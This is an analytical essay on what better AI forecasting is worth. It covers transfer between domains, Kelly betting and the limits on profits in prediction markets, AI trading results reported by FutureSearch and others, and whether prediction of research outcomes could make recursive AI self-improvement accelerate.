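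DragonGod and the commenters were partly answering different questions. DragonGod showed that on a single bet with fixed stakes, each additional nine of accuracy (going from 90% to 99%, for example) is worth less than the one before. The commenters showed that this doesn't determine the returns to greater ability, which also depend on how many valuable questions there are on which predictions could still become much more accurate. Neither side showed how many such questions there are.

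Some hard questions will never become easy, because their irreducible error is high. Accuracy also has less room to improve on yes-or-no questions, because guessing gives 50% accuracy rather than near zero. The argument works best for open-ended questions, such as which of a thousand compounds will work as a drug. If the questions come from different domains, the argument also depends on accuracy transferring between them.

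### Ten domains and the value of transfer

A simple example shows how much transfer can matter. Suppose a company makes decisions in ten domains, and in each one it would gain $10 million by going from its present accuracy to the highest achievable. It then trains a forecaster in one domain and removes 10% of the avoidable error there, which is worth $1 million. If the transfer coefficient is c, the training also removes 10% × c of the avoidable error in each of the other nine. The total gain is

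$1 million × (1 + 9c)

With a coefficient of 0, the company gains $1 million. With a coefficient of 0.3, each of the other nine domains adds $300,000, for a total of $3.7 million. With a coefficient of 1, the total is $10 million. Any of these could be realistic, because the experiments described earlier didn't measure the coefficient between clearly separate subjects.

The example assumes that value is proportional to the avoidable error removed. This is reasonable for a company that makes many different decisions in each domain, since the thresholds for changing them average out. It is less reasonable if each domain has one large decision, because weak transfer could then be measurable but too small to change the decision, and so have no economic value. For example, if removing less than 5% of the avoidable error changes no decision, a coefficient of 0.3 adds nothing, because it removes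 only 3% in each of the other domains. The total gain then falls from $3.7 million to $1 million.

It also assumes the coefficient is the same for every domain. If the coefficient is 0.6 for three domains that share causes with the first and 0 for the other six, the total gain is $2.8 million. A negative coefficient would reduce the gain.

The company might also be able to train the forecaster separately in every domain. If each round of training costs $200,000 and removes 10% of the avoidable error in its domain, the company can gain $10 million for $2 million without any transfer. With a coefficient of 1, it gains the same $10 million for $200,000. Transfer then saves $1.8 million in training costs, much less than the $9 million difference between coefficients of 0 and 1. Transfer is worth most where separate training is expensive or impossible, for example because a domain has few past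 cases to learn from.

Finally, the example assumes that the company can act on its forecasts at no extra cost, that the gain in one domain doesn't reduce the gain in another, and that the value of a forecast doesn't depend on what other people know. The last assumption is roughly true for a shopkeeper boarding up windows, but not for a trader, whose profit depends on being more accurate than the market price.

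## What a better forecaster can earn in markets

A trader profits from a forecast only if it contains something the market price doesn't already reflect. On a prediction market, a "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents implies a 50% chance. A "no" contract pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. The trader's edge is the gap between a more accurate probability and the price. A trader who correctly puts the chance at 54% has an edge of four percentage points and would make an average of four cents on each "yes" contract bought at 50 cents.

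The value of transfer to a trader therefore depends on how accurate the market price already is. Suppose training in one domain lowers a forecaster's Brier score in another from 0.20 to 0.17, while the market price there scores 0.16. A company could benefit from using the forecaster to plan production, but a trader would usually earn nothing, because the price is still more accurate. A further fall to 0.15 could be very profitable for the trader.

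A forecaster that is less accurate than the price can still have an edge if it makes different mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* tested its system on 1,610 questions from a heavily traded prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. A trader with such a system has a smaller edge than the raw forecasts suggest. If the best combination gives the system a weight of 30%, a forecast of 64% at a price of 50% implies a probability of about 54%, so the edge is about 4 points rather than 14.

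### How much to bet

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money gamblers with an edge should bet to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. For a contract with price m and a true probability p that is higher than m,

share to bet = (p − m) ÷ (1 − m)

growth per bet = p × ln(p ÷ m) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − m))

At a price of 50%, the share is twice the edge. A trader with $1,000 and an edge of four points bets $80, and ends up with $1,080 if the bet wins and $920 if it loses. Average growth is 0.54 × ln 1.08 + 0.46 × ln 0.92 = 0.0032, or about 0.3% per bet. (Growth here is the average change in the logarithm of wealth, which determines how fast money compounds.)

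For small edges at even odds, the growth formula is close to

growth per bet ≈ 2 × edge²

A larger edge raises both the profit per dollar bet and the number of dollars worth betting, so doubling the edge makes money grow about four times as fast. DragonGod's insurer had diminishing returns partly because its stake on each policy was fixed, whereas a Kelly bettor stakes more as confidence rises.

These increasing returns don't last. A bet at even odds can at most double the trader's money, and growth approaches one doubling per bet as the forecaster approaches certainty. Growth is 0.53 doublings per bet at 90% confidence, 0.92 at 99% and 0.99 at 99.9%, so going from 99% to 99.9% adds much less than going from 90% to 99%.

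Whether small edges have increasing returns also depends on how accuracy is measured. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the average squared edge equals the forecaster's lead over the price in Brier score, so growth at even odds is about twice that lead. Each 0.01 of Brier score then adds about 2% per bet, so returns are constant on this measure. Growth exactly equals the lead in logarithmic score, so a forecaster who beats the price by a tenth of a bit per question doubles their money about every ten bets.

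Betting twice the Kelly share cuts growth to about zero, because the losses cancel out the gains. An overconfident forecaster makes this mistake without meaning to. Someone who believes they have an edge of 14 points, but really has 7, bets 28% of their money instead of 14%, which is twice the Kelly share. Many gamblers therefore bet half the Kelly share, which gives about three quarters of the maximum growth.

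### What Alexander's estimates imply

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander's three ceilings correspond to average forecasts of 54%, 56% and 62% for events that the market prices at 50% and that go on to happen. The typical edge behind the four-point gain is much larger than four points, though he concedes that the gain may sound disappointing.

Take the earlier example of a well-calibrated AI that gives 64% to half of the events priced at 50% and 36% to the other half. Out of 200 such events, 64 of the first hundred happen and 36 of the second hundred. The average forecast for the events that happened is then

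(64 × 64% + 36 × 36%) ÷ 100 ≈ 54%

The AI was 14 points away from the price on every question, but the average is only four points above 50% because it includes 36 events that the AI thought unlikely. In general,

average forecast for events that happen = 50% + 2 × average squared edge

An average of 54% therefore means an average squared edge of 0.02, whose square root is about 0.14, or 14 points. The table shows the growth an edge of that size would bring, and the growth if the true edge were only 4, 6 or 12 points.

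| Average forecast for events that happen | Typical edge | Growth per bet | Growth if the edge were only 4, 6 or 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 14 points | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| 56% | 17 points | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| 62% | 24 points | 12.5% | 2.9% |

Over 100 successive bets, growth of 4% per bet would typically multiply a trader's money by about 55, compared with 1.4 for growth of 0.3%.

The calculation assumes that half of the events priced at 50% happen, that the AI is well calibrated on these particular questions, and that the trader bets the Kelly share. It also assumes that there are no fees, that the bets are too small to move the price, and that each bet settles before the next one starts. The calibration assumption can fail even if the AI is well calibrated over all its questions, because it can still be overconfident on the ones where it disagrees with the market. Those questions include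 most of the cases in which it has missed something.

Current systems seem to typically disagree with the market by much less than 14 points. On 26 February 2026, FutureSearch ran its forecaster on 153 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. The forecast differed from the price by 14 or more points on only 11 of them, and the thirtieth-largest gap was six points. The comparison is rough because many of the prices were far from 50%, but a typical gap of 14 points would be a large change from current systems.

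### Many bets and shared mistakes

A trader with a small edge needs many bets to profit reliably. An even-money bet of $1 with a four-point edge earns eight cents on average, but each bet wins or loses a whole dollar. With 100 independent bets, the average profit is $8 and the standard deviation is $10, so the trader still has about a 20% chance of losing money. With 400 bets, the average is $32 and the standard deviation is $20, and the chance of a loss falls to about 5%.

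Richard Grinold, an investment researcher, stated this as a general law in 1989:

risk-adjusted return = skill × √(number of independent bets)

Risk-adjusted return is the average profit divided by its standard deviation. Skill is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and breadth is investors' term for the number of independent bets. In the example, skill is 0.08, and multiplying it by the square root of breadth gives a risk-adjusted return of 0.8 with 100 bets and 1.6 with 400.

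Forecasting skill is worth more in markets if it transfers across domains, because the forecaster can find more good bets. A forecaster with an edge only in politics might find 40 a year. If the whole edge carries over to nine other domains of the same size, the forecaster has 400 good bets a year, and the risk-adjusted return is about 3.2 times as high. If the edge doesn't carry over, bets in those domains add risk without adding profit.

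Breadth also helps explain how AI systems could earn more than people who forecast equally well. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that a person may spend hours finding and modeling a mispriced market, then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can bet on hundreds of markets every week.

But if one model makes all the forecasts, its mistakes may affect many bets at once. When the results of n bets have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they reduce risk only as much as this number of independent bets:

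n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, 100 bets count as only 100 ÷ 10.9, or about 9, independent bets. The correlation lowers the risk-adjusted return in the example from 0.8 to 0.24 and raises the chance of losing money from 20% to about 40%. Adding more bets hardly helps, since even a million would count as only 10.

Some of the bets in the trading record that FutureSearch (2026) publishes depended on the same event. Its simulated portfolios made four bets against a permanent peace deal between the US and Iran, with deadlines of 15 June, 30 June, 31 July and the end of the year. A single deal in June decided all four, which lost about $14,100 in total. Three bets on the Peruvian presidential election lost another $11,700 when Keiko Fujimori won. In FutureSearch's February list, five of the 30 largest disagreements with the market were about Greenland, and in all five the forecaster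 thought an American acquisition less likely than traders did.

A careful trader can see these correlations in the questions themselves and limit the total bet on any one event. A shared assumption is harder to notice. In the interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Schwarz describes using 33 linked forecasts to predict how access to Anthropic's Claude Fable model would return after a US export control. Almost all of them were based on the assumption that Americans would regain access before foreigners, but everyone regained it at the same time. Schwarz isn't sure whether this was a mistake or bad luck, but he suspects that all his scenarios shared the same faulty reasoning.

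A forecaster whose skill transfers fully may be particularly exposed to this problem. If their edge in every domain comes from one method, an error in that method affects every domain. Mistakes by separate specialists would probably be less correlated, but each specialist would need their own training.

### What stops the growth

At 4% growth per bet, $1,000 would become about $55 million after 273 bets, but the trader would run out of people to bet against at a good price long before then.

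Capacity is the amount of money a trader can bet on an edge before their own bets move the price enough to remove it. Suppose 1,000 contracts are for sale at 50 cents, another 1,000 at 51 cents, and so on, and the true probability is 64%. Buying everything up to 63 cents costs about $7,900 and brings an expected profit of $1,050. This is the most anyone can expect to make from the question, whether they have $10,000 or $10 million. If the edge is 7 points instead of 14, the maximum is $280. The maximum profit still rises roughly with the square of the edge, but it no longer grows with the trader's wealth.

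FutureSearch describes a similar calculation for Polymarket. An AI agent fetched the order book, which lists the contracts on offer at each price, and calculated the expected profit from trading everything between the current price and the forecast. This calculation assumes the forecasts are right, so an overconfident forecaster will overestimate how much they can trade at a profit.

Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices hurt small edges most. If they add two cents to the cost of a contract at 50, an edge of 4 points shrinks to 2 and growth falls by three quarters, while an edge of 14 points shrinks to 12 and growth falls by only about a quarter. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who says they trade at high speed for a living gives an extreme case. If the best offer to buy is 20 cents and the best offer to sell is 80, the market gives almost no information about the probability,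 and a forecaster who is sure the probability is 60% has no profitable contract to buy.

The value of a bet also depends on how long it takes to settle. A bet that grows a trader's money by 4% is excellent if it settles tomorrow, but may be little better than interest on savings if it takes a year. Holding several bets at once helps only up to a point, because each bet with a 14-point edge calls for 28% of the trader's money, and four would require 112%.

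Bets that settle quickly have a different disadvantage, since other people may already know the answer. For this reason, FutureSearch excludes markets that settle within ten days. It also excludes questions whose outcome insiders probably know, such as those about reality shows that have already been filmed. In February 2026, the radio station WYSU (2026) reported that a $500,000 bet on Kalshi that Lady Gaga would appear at an event had led to accusations that the bettor had inside information. Trading on such information is illegal on US prediction markets, but a forecaster can still lose money to someone who does it.

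FutureSearch leaves out sport and cryptocurrency as well, because specialist traders there have data and statistical models that its research agents lack. The company sells a general-purpose forecaster, but doesn't expect it to have an edge in every domain. The forecaster's skill may carry over to sport and still earn nothing there if the market price is more accurate than its forecasts.

A forecaster who is right about the world can still lose money by misreading a contract's rules. FutureSearch's February list has two questions with almost identical wording about whether the US would take control of part of Greenland before 2027. Traders priced one at 41% and the other at 15%, presumably because the rules for settling them differed.

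### Rivals and the cost of information

Competition from traders with the same AI may be the most important limit on profits. If ten traders all know that a contract priced at 50% is worth 64%, the first to buy takes most of the profit and raises the price for the others. One reader of Astral Codex Ten concluded that nobody could ever beat the market with AI superforecasters, because everyone will use them if they are good and they won't help otherwise.

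In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why market prices can't fully reflect all information when information is costly. If they did, nobody could profit by collecting more, so nobody would pay to collect it, and prices couldn't reflect it. Prices must therefore stay wrong enough that people can make money by correcting them. That money has to come from traders who have other reasons to trade, such as reducing a risk or enjoying a gamble.

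Suppose it costs $100 to research the question in the order book above. When the price is four cents too low, buying all the underpriced contracts brings an expected profit of $100, which just covers the research, so traders have no reason to correct smaller errors. If the cost falls to $10, they will correct errors down to about one cent. FutureSearch puts its own cost at about $0.60 per question, far less than a person would charge for several hours' work.

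Cheap AI forecasts should therefore make prices more accurate and further accuracy less profitable. A trader with a better model than everyone else can earn a lot, but only until others have that model too. New events keep creating errors to correct, as another commenter pointed out, so the profit needn't disappear entirely. Competition should push it down towards the cost of finding and trading on the errors.

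### Private profit and social value

A trader's profit from a forecast is a poor measure of what the forecast is worth to society. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished the two in 1971. Suppose a trader learns an hour before everyone else that frost has destroyed an orange crop, and buys oranges at the old price. The trader gains what the sellers lose, and the supply of oranges doesn't change. If nobody can use the news in that hour except to trade, it has no social value, and any money the trader spent to get it early is wasted.

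In a modern example from WYSU, some traders buy TV antennas to follow live events a fraction of a second ahead of others, because people bet six-figure sums on which words a speaker will use. Hearing a word slightly earlier can be profitable, but it is hard to think of a decision it would improve.

Early information has social value if it leads someone to do something useful, such as boarding up a window before a storm. Accurate prices can spread that information to people who never trade. Fortune (2026) notes that anyone can follow Kalshi's forecasts of interest-rate decisions by the minute, whereas the New York Fed surveys bond dealers only every six weeks. But this helps only if people use the prices. Schwarz says he once strongly predicted that large, visible prediction markets would lead to wiser government decisions. He sees no sign of this so far, though he allows that habits may take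 time to change.

Trading profits can understate the benefit of better prediction as well as overstate it. A monsoon forecast, for example, may be worth a great deal to farmers but earn its producer almost nothing.

### What AI forecasters have earned so far

A founder of Preseen told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the figure as roughly $1.9 million and names the founder as Theo Summer. Agarwal is an investor in Preseen, so this isn't independent confirmation, and neither account mentions an audit. Agarwal also says the trading took place before the company existed, and doesn't say that an AI chose the bets.

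Turning $35 into $2 million takes almost 16 doublings, or one every two weeks. At 4% growth per bet, it would take about 270 successive bets. That is possible for someone who trades every day, particularly at the start, when the bets are too small to move any price. But we hear about this account because it did so well, and others may have started with $35 and lost it.

When Alexander asked whether he could do it again, the founder said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. The size of the market supports his answer. Another seven months at the same rate would have turned $2 million into more than $110 billion, while a venture capital firm estimated in December 2025, according to Fortune, that all prediction markets together were trading at an annual rate of $40 billion to $50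 billion.

Even if the profit is real, it may not have come from better forecasts. Schwarz says most AIs making money on Polymarket don't try to predict events better than others. Instead, they earn the gap between buying and selling prices, exploit differences between related prices, or react to news first, any of which can be very profitable.

FutureSearch publishes more detail about its own trading, although it too is a seller and nobody seems to have audited the results. Its three prediction-market portfolios each started with $100,000, and on 11 August 2026 they stood as follows:

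| Portfolio | Started | Return | Bets won and lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, simulated | 26 February | +49.8% | 44 won, 39 lost |
| Polymarket, simulated | 24 April | −19.6% | 24 won, 21 lost |
| Kalshi, real money | 9 June | +5.9% | none settled |

The two simulated portfolios won almost the same share of their bets, 53%, so their returns differed because of the size and price of the bets. Together they gained about $30,200, including $26,600 from a single bet on the Seoul mayoral election. FutureSearch's forecaster gave the favourite an 87% chance and the market gave him 90%, so the portfolio bought contracts against him for ten cents each, and he lost. Buying at that price was reasonable if the contracts were worth 13 cents, but the forecaster's own estimate gave the bet an 87% chance of failing. Without that win, the combined return would have been about 2%. Schwarz himself says FutureSearch's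 results swing widely because the sample is small.

FutureSearch's stock portfolio is also simulated. In August 2025, the company forecast the revenue, profit margins and shareholder payouts of the S&P 500 companies up to 2035 and estimated what each company was worth. It then ranked the companies within each industry by how undervalued they looked. The portfolio bought the top company in each industry and bet against the bottom half. It bet against Ford, even though FutureSearch valued Ford at nearly four times its market price, because General Motors looked even more undervalued.

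After a year the portfolio had gained 27.5%, four percentage points more than the index's 23.5%. The 25% lead over the stock market that Alexander heard about was probably the total return. Alexander also heard that the portfolio was market-neutral, but it tended to rise by about half a percent when the market rose by one percent. FutureSearch calculates that the portfolio earned 10.9% a year beyond what this exposure to the market explains. The figures leave out commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares to bet against.

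A single year is too short to rule out luck. Judging from FutureSearch's figures, the part of the portfolio's return that didn't follow the market had a standard deviation of about 13% a year, so a gain of 10.9% is less than one standard deviation from zero. If both numbers stayed the same, the gain would take five or six years to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. The portfolio also had a slightly lower ratio of return to volatility than the index, 1.45 compared with 1.51. But FutureSearch published the forecasts before the returns were known, which rules out hindsight.

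Tests by people who don't sell forecasts would be more convincing, but they are few and small. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Two made a profit and four lost money. The test was short, the bets were risky, and the models traded in a domain that FutureSearch avoids, so it is weak evidence about forecasts of world events. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes a more relevant project, an academic study in which an AI agent suggests trades on Kalshi's political markets. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its system was highly competitive with market prices on live questions, but the sample was modest, and matching the price isn't enough to make money.

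Public results may also miss the most successful traders, because hedge funds with a real edge have a reason to hide it, unlike sellers of forecasts, who have a reason to advertise their profits. Schwarz recalls one fund that tried to judge, within five minutes of news breaking, whether an event was serious enough to make Bitcoin's price more volatile. He doubts that anyone watching the market would notice even if the method worked.

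## Whether the returns compound

Better forecasts could help produce better forecasters in two ways. In the economic loop, a forecaster's profits buy computing power, which makes the next forecaster more accurate and more profitable. In the research loop, better forecasts help AI researchers choose what to try, so they build a better forecaster sooner.

The economic loop is weak if the profits come from trading, because traders can use an edge on only a limited amount of money. It also weakens if computing power has diminishing returns. Suppose every doubling of a firm's annual spending on computing power adds $3 million a year to its earnings before that cost. Doubling from $1 million to $2 million is worthwhile, as is doubling again to $4 million. Going from $4 million to $8 million would cost an extra $4 million and add only $3 million, so the firm stops increasing its spending at $4 million,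 even though its forecasts could still improve.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that this would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats this as an open question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more capable a mind becomes by using its abilities to improve its own algorithms or to get more and faster computers.

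He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because it relied on the 0.6% of neutrons that appear after a delay. With the same k from immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of an AI feedback loop would likewise depend on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as on its return, and an AI can rewrite software much faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

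Yudkowsky doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium, and he sets out an argument for each possible range of k:

- **Below 1 (fizzle).** Most search problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so a million copies of a genius would achieve only a little more than one.
- **Slightly above 1 (combustion).** The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI would gradually raise the growth rate.
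- **Well above 1 (explosion).** People have never been able to redesign their own brains, but an AI could improve its own algorithms, so it should improve much faster than human civilisation has.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligence explosion is possible, partly on the grounds that human evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence. But evolution and AI research search for improvements in different ways, so this is indirect evidence at best.

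DragonGod distinguished three rates of return: how much practical results improve with cognitive capability, how much capability improves with computing power and data, and how much capability improves when a system works on its own design or its successor's. The insurance model was meant to estimate the first. DragonGod suspected that all three diminish, but had a worked example only for the first. That example doesn't settle whether self-improvement can accelerate. An insurer may gain almost nothing from raising its accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99%, while an AI that chooses experiments slightly better may still make the next AI much better.

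### The condition for acceleration

Progress speeds up if, with each generation of AI, the speed of research grows by a larger factor than the amount of research needed. Suppose the first new generation takes a year, and each generation needs twice as much research as the last. If each one makes research 1.5 times faster, the next takes 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 years, and every later generation takes a third longer than the one before. If each one makes research three times faster, the next takes 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 years, and every later generation takes a third less time than the one before.

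Ten generations would take about 50 years at the lower speed-up and just under three years at the higher one. At the higher speed-up, the tenth generation would take less than ten days, which is probably unrealistic because training and testing a model takes time however good the design is.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the condition in a form that researchers can try to measure. They use elasticities, which are the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Progress in AI accelerates by itself if

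return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is how much algorithms improve for each 1% of extra research effort. The effect of capability on research is how much effective research effort a more capable AI adds. The effect of algorithms on capability is how much more capable the AI becomes when its algorithms improve. Algorithms are twice as efficient if they reach the same capability with half the training computation.

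In the example, the product is about 0.58 (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2) when research gets 1.5 times faster per generation, and about 1.58 (ln 3 ÷ ln 2) when it gets three times faster. If the product is below 1, AI still speeds up research, but progress slows unless people keep adding researchers or computing power. Good's argument is incomplete. Even an AI that does all the research may not cause an explosion, because the remaining improvements may get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them.

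### Choosing which experiments to run

In the research loop, researchers use prediction mainly to decide which ideas to test. A laboratory whose experiments succeed 5% of the time needs an average of 20 experiments per success, and if ranking ideas better raises that rate to 10%, it needs 10.

Better ranking reduces the number of experiments needed for each success, but the remaining experiments and other work still take time. Suppose each experiment takes a week, the laboratory runs one at a time, and each success also needs 20 weeks of other work, such as writing code. Cutting the experiments from 20 to 10 then cuts the total from 40 weeks to 30, which makes research 1.33 times faster. A perfect predictor would need one experiment, for a total of 21 weeks, which is only 1.9 times faster than at the start. If the laboratory can run 20 experiments at once, better ranking saves computing power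 but hardly any time.

Saving computing power could still be important. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If all those experiments were tests of candidate ideas, halving the number needed per success would free 45% of the total. The true figure is probably lower because some experiments may have had other purposes, though nobody outside the company knows exactly what they were for.

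Failed ideas also use up researchers' time. The Decoder describes a study by METR of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Eighty-two improvements had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated, very roughly, that each 1% speed-up took 16 hours of human work. Interviews with two of the most active contributors suggested that most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. If failed ideas took 12 of the 16 hours, a predictor that eliminated half of them would cut the total to 10 hours.

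### A model of prioritised search

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2024) models innovation as a search through a very large number of combinations, such as the ingredients of a new material. Tests are costly, so the innovator uses a predictive model to rank the candidates and tests the most promising first. The ranking gives a hazard function, which is the chance that each test will succeed if all the earlier ones have failed.

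Suppose a company has ten independent candidates whose chances of working average 8%. A test costs $1 million and a success is worth $10 million, so a test is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10%. The table shows the results of different rankings if the company stops at its first success.

| Predictor | Chance of success, in order of testing | Tests worth planning | Chance of finding a success | Expected profit |
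|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8%, 8%, 8%, 8% … | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| Weak | 12%, 11%, 9%, 9% … | 2 | 22% | $0.3 million |
| Good | 30%, 20%, 12%, 7% … | 3 | 51% | $2.8 million |

The good predictor makes the search profitable by identifying which candidates are more likely to work. Each candidate's chance of success is unchanged, and the average over all ten is still 8%, so the gain comes entirely from better discrimination.

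Better prediction also leads the company to run more tests here, because the good predictor finds three worth their cost. If the company had the capacity for only one, its expected profit would be $2 million instead of $2.8 million. Agrawal and colleagues similarly find in their own model that, under certain conditions, more accurate prediction makes success more likely and the search shorter, but that the gains may not appear without a large investment in testing capacity. Writing later in *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) expect the benefits to vary between fields and stages of research. They contrast biology, where data are plentiful, with physics, where there are few unexplained results to learn from.

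### Can models predict research results?

In neuroscience, a 2024 test called BrainBench gave language models and human experts two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered one. The models picked the real version about 81% of the time and the experts about 63%. But someone who knew the result wrote the rest of the abstract, so its wording may have hinted at the answer.

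In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict the results of AI research. They described two methods with the same goal, such as getting a model to break its safety rules, and asked the language models which had done better on a set of benchmarks. After fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without fine-tuning, it scored about 51%.

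They also asked experts in language processing to judge 45 difficult pairs, with five experts on each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, this comparison is much less certain than the result on the full set. Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the human score to 60%.

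Because papers usually report that a new method beats an older one, the system could also have scored well on published results by simply picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the system was about as accurate when the older method had won as when the newer one had. On 35 unpublished ideas, which the model could not have seen, accuracy was 63.6%, which is lower than on the published pairs but still suggests that the system has some real predictive ability.

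Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that small fine-tuned models matched or beat leading general-purpose ones at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Their work covers only language processing, and they haven't yet shown how much the predictions would help researchers choose between ideas.

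### Reusing experience from other experiments

A laboratory needs to know which of two ideas is better and how much each would help its own model. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 experiments in nine research environments, each with a starting model, its data, a computing budget and a measure of success. The experiments ranged from adjusting a model's learning rate to changing its architecture, and used almost 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

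Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 predict how much untried changes would help in each environment. They measured its skill by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes matches the real order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across five environments, showing the model earlier results from the same environment raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five environments, showing it results only from the other four raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

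This is near transfer, because all five environments involved training similar language models from scratch. Wang and colleagues haven't shown that experience training a model helps predict, say, how to run it faster.

They also give an example of transfer failing. Changes to an optimiser called Muon, an algorithm that adjusts a model during training, had mostly helped in other environments, so a simple statistical method predicted that one such change would help in the Nanochat environment. The change made the model worse because Nanochat already used Muon. Claude predicted the result almost exactly, even without any records.

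Better predictions led to better choices. When Claude had to pick three changes out of 16, records from other environments roughly halved the gain it lost by missing the best one, from 0.0025 to 0.0012 on the measure of model quality. Random picks lost 0.0111, so Claude's general knowledge alone removed about 77% of the loss, and adding the records raised this to 89%.

In a final experiment, which comes closer to the research loop, Claude chose 24 changes to test in one environment over eight rounds and learned from the results. The best change it found was 11.6% better when it began with 244 records from other environments than when it began with none, and 15.8% better when the records came from the same environment. Records from other environments therefore gave about 73% of the improvement (11.6 ÷ 15.8), though this is an average of only five runs. The gains are useful but modest, and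 collecting the records took a lot of computing power. Wang and colleagues note that better predictions alone don't guarantee more effective research.

### Does general forecasting skill carry over?

It is unclear whether a model that forecasts world events well will also predict the results of experiments well. Researchers could test this directly by scoring the same models on both kinds of question, then training some of them only on world events and checking whether their predictions about experiments improve.

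The indirect evidence is mixed. OpenAI's o3 was the best of the 12 models that Lu tested on ordinary forecasting questions, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' pairs of research ideas, even with a tool that retrieved relevant papers. This suggests predicting research depends on something other than general forecasting skill. However, the scoring may understate o3's ability, because every model answered each pair twice, with the ideas in a different order, and an inconsistent answer counted as wrong.

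Claude Opus 5's correlation of 0.63 without records suggests that newer general-purpose models know much more about which experiments work, but they may have read more AI research rather than become better forecasters. In one environment Wang and colleagues tested, raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. With records, the weakest of 13 models beat the strongest model without them.

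In the BIN model's terms, these gains probably come mainly from more information, which is usually specific to a subject. A company that wants to predict its own experiments may therefore benefit more from keeping good records, including records of failed experiments, than from training a model to forecast elections.

### How strong the research loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the product that has to exceed 1. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both recently grown about threefold a year, so they took the return to research as 1. Each 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by about 6.5% on their scale. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

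They then estimated the actual gain. Anthropic's staff reported that its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, and the best model in the comparison scored 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. The gain per point is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9%, and the product is 0.56. That is close to the example in which research gets 1.5 times faster but twice as hard.

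This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The table applies the same formula to other values that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| Productivity with AI | Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain per point | Gain needed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 10 times | 9% | 7% | 1.2 |

A doubling of productivity is the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by METR, where Tom Cunningham works. The tenfold figure, a recent estimate of all improvements in algorithms, would put the loop above the threshold. But research effort may also have grown by much more than threefold, in which case the return to research is lower than the last row assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months.

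The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) quotes two co-authors who call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is best read as weak evidence that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining.

### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code rather than their value. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from a survey of 130 Anthropic employees, who compared their output with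 AI to what they thought they would have produced without it. The median answer was about four times, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Anthropic's figures and the 9% estimate therefore aren't independent evidence.

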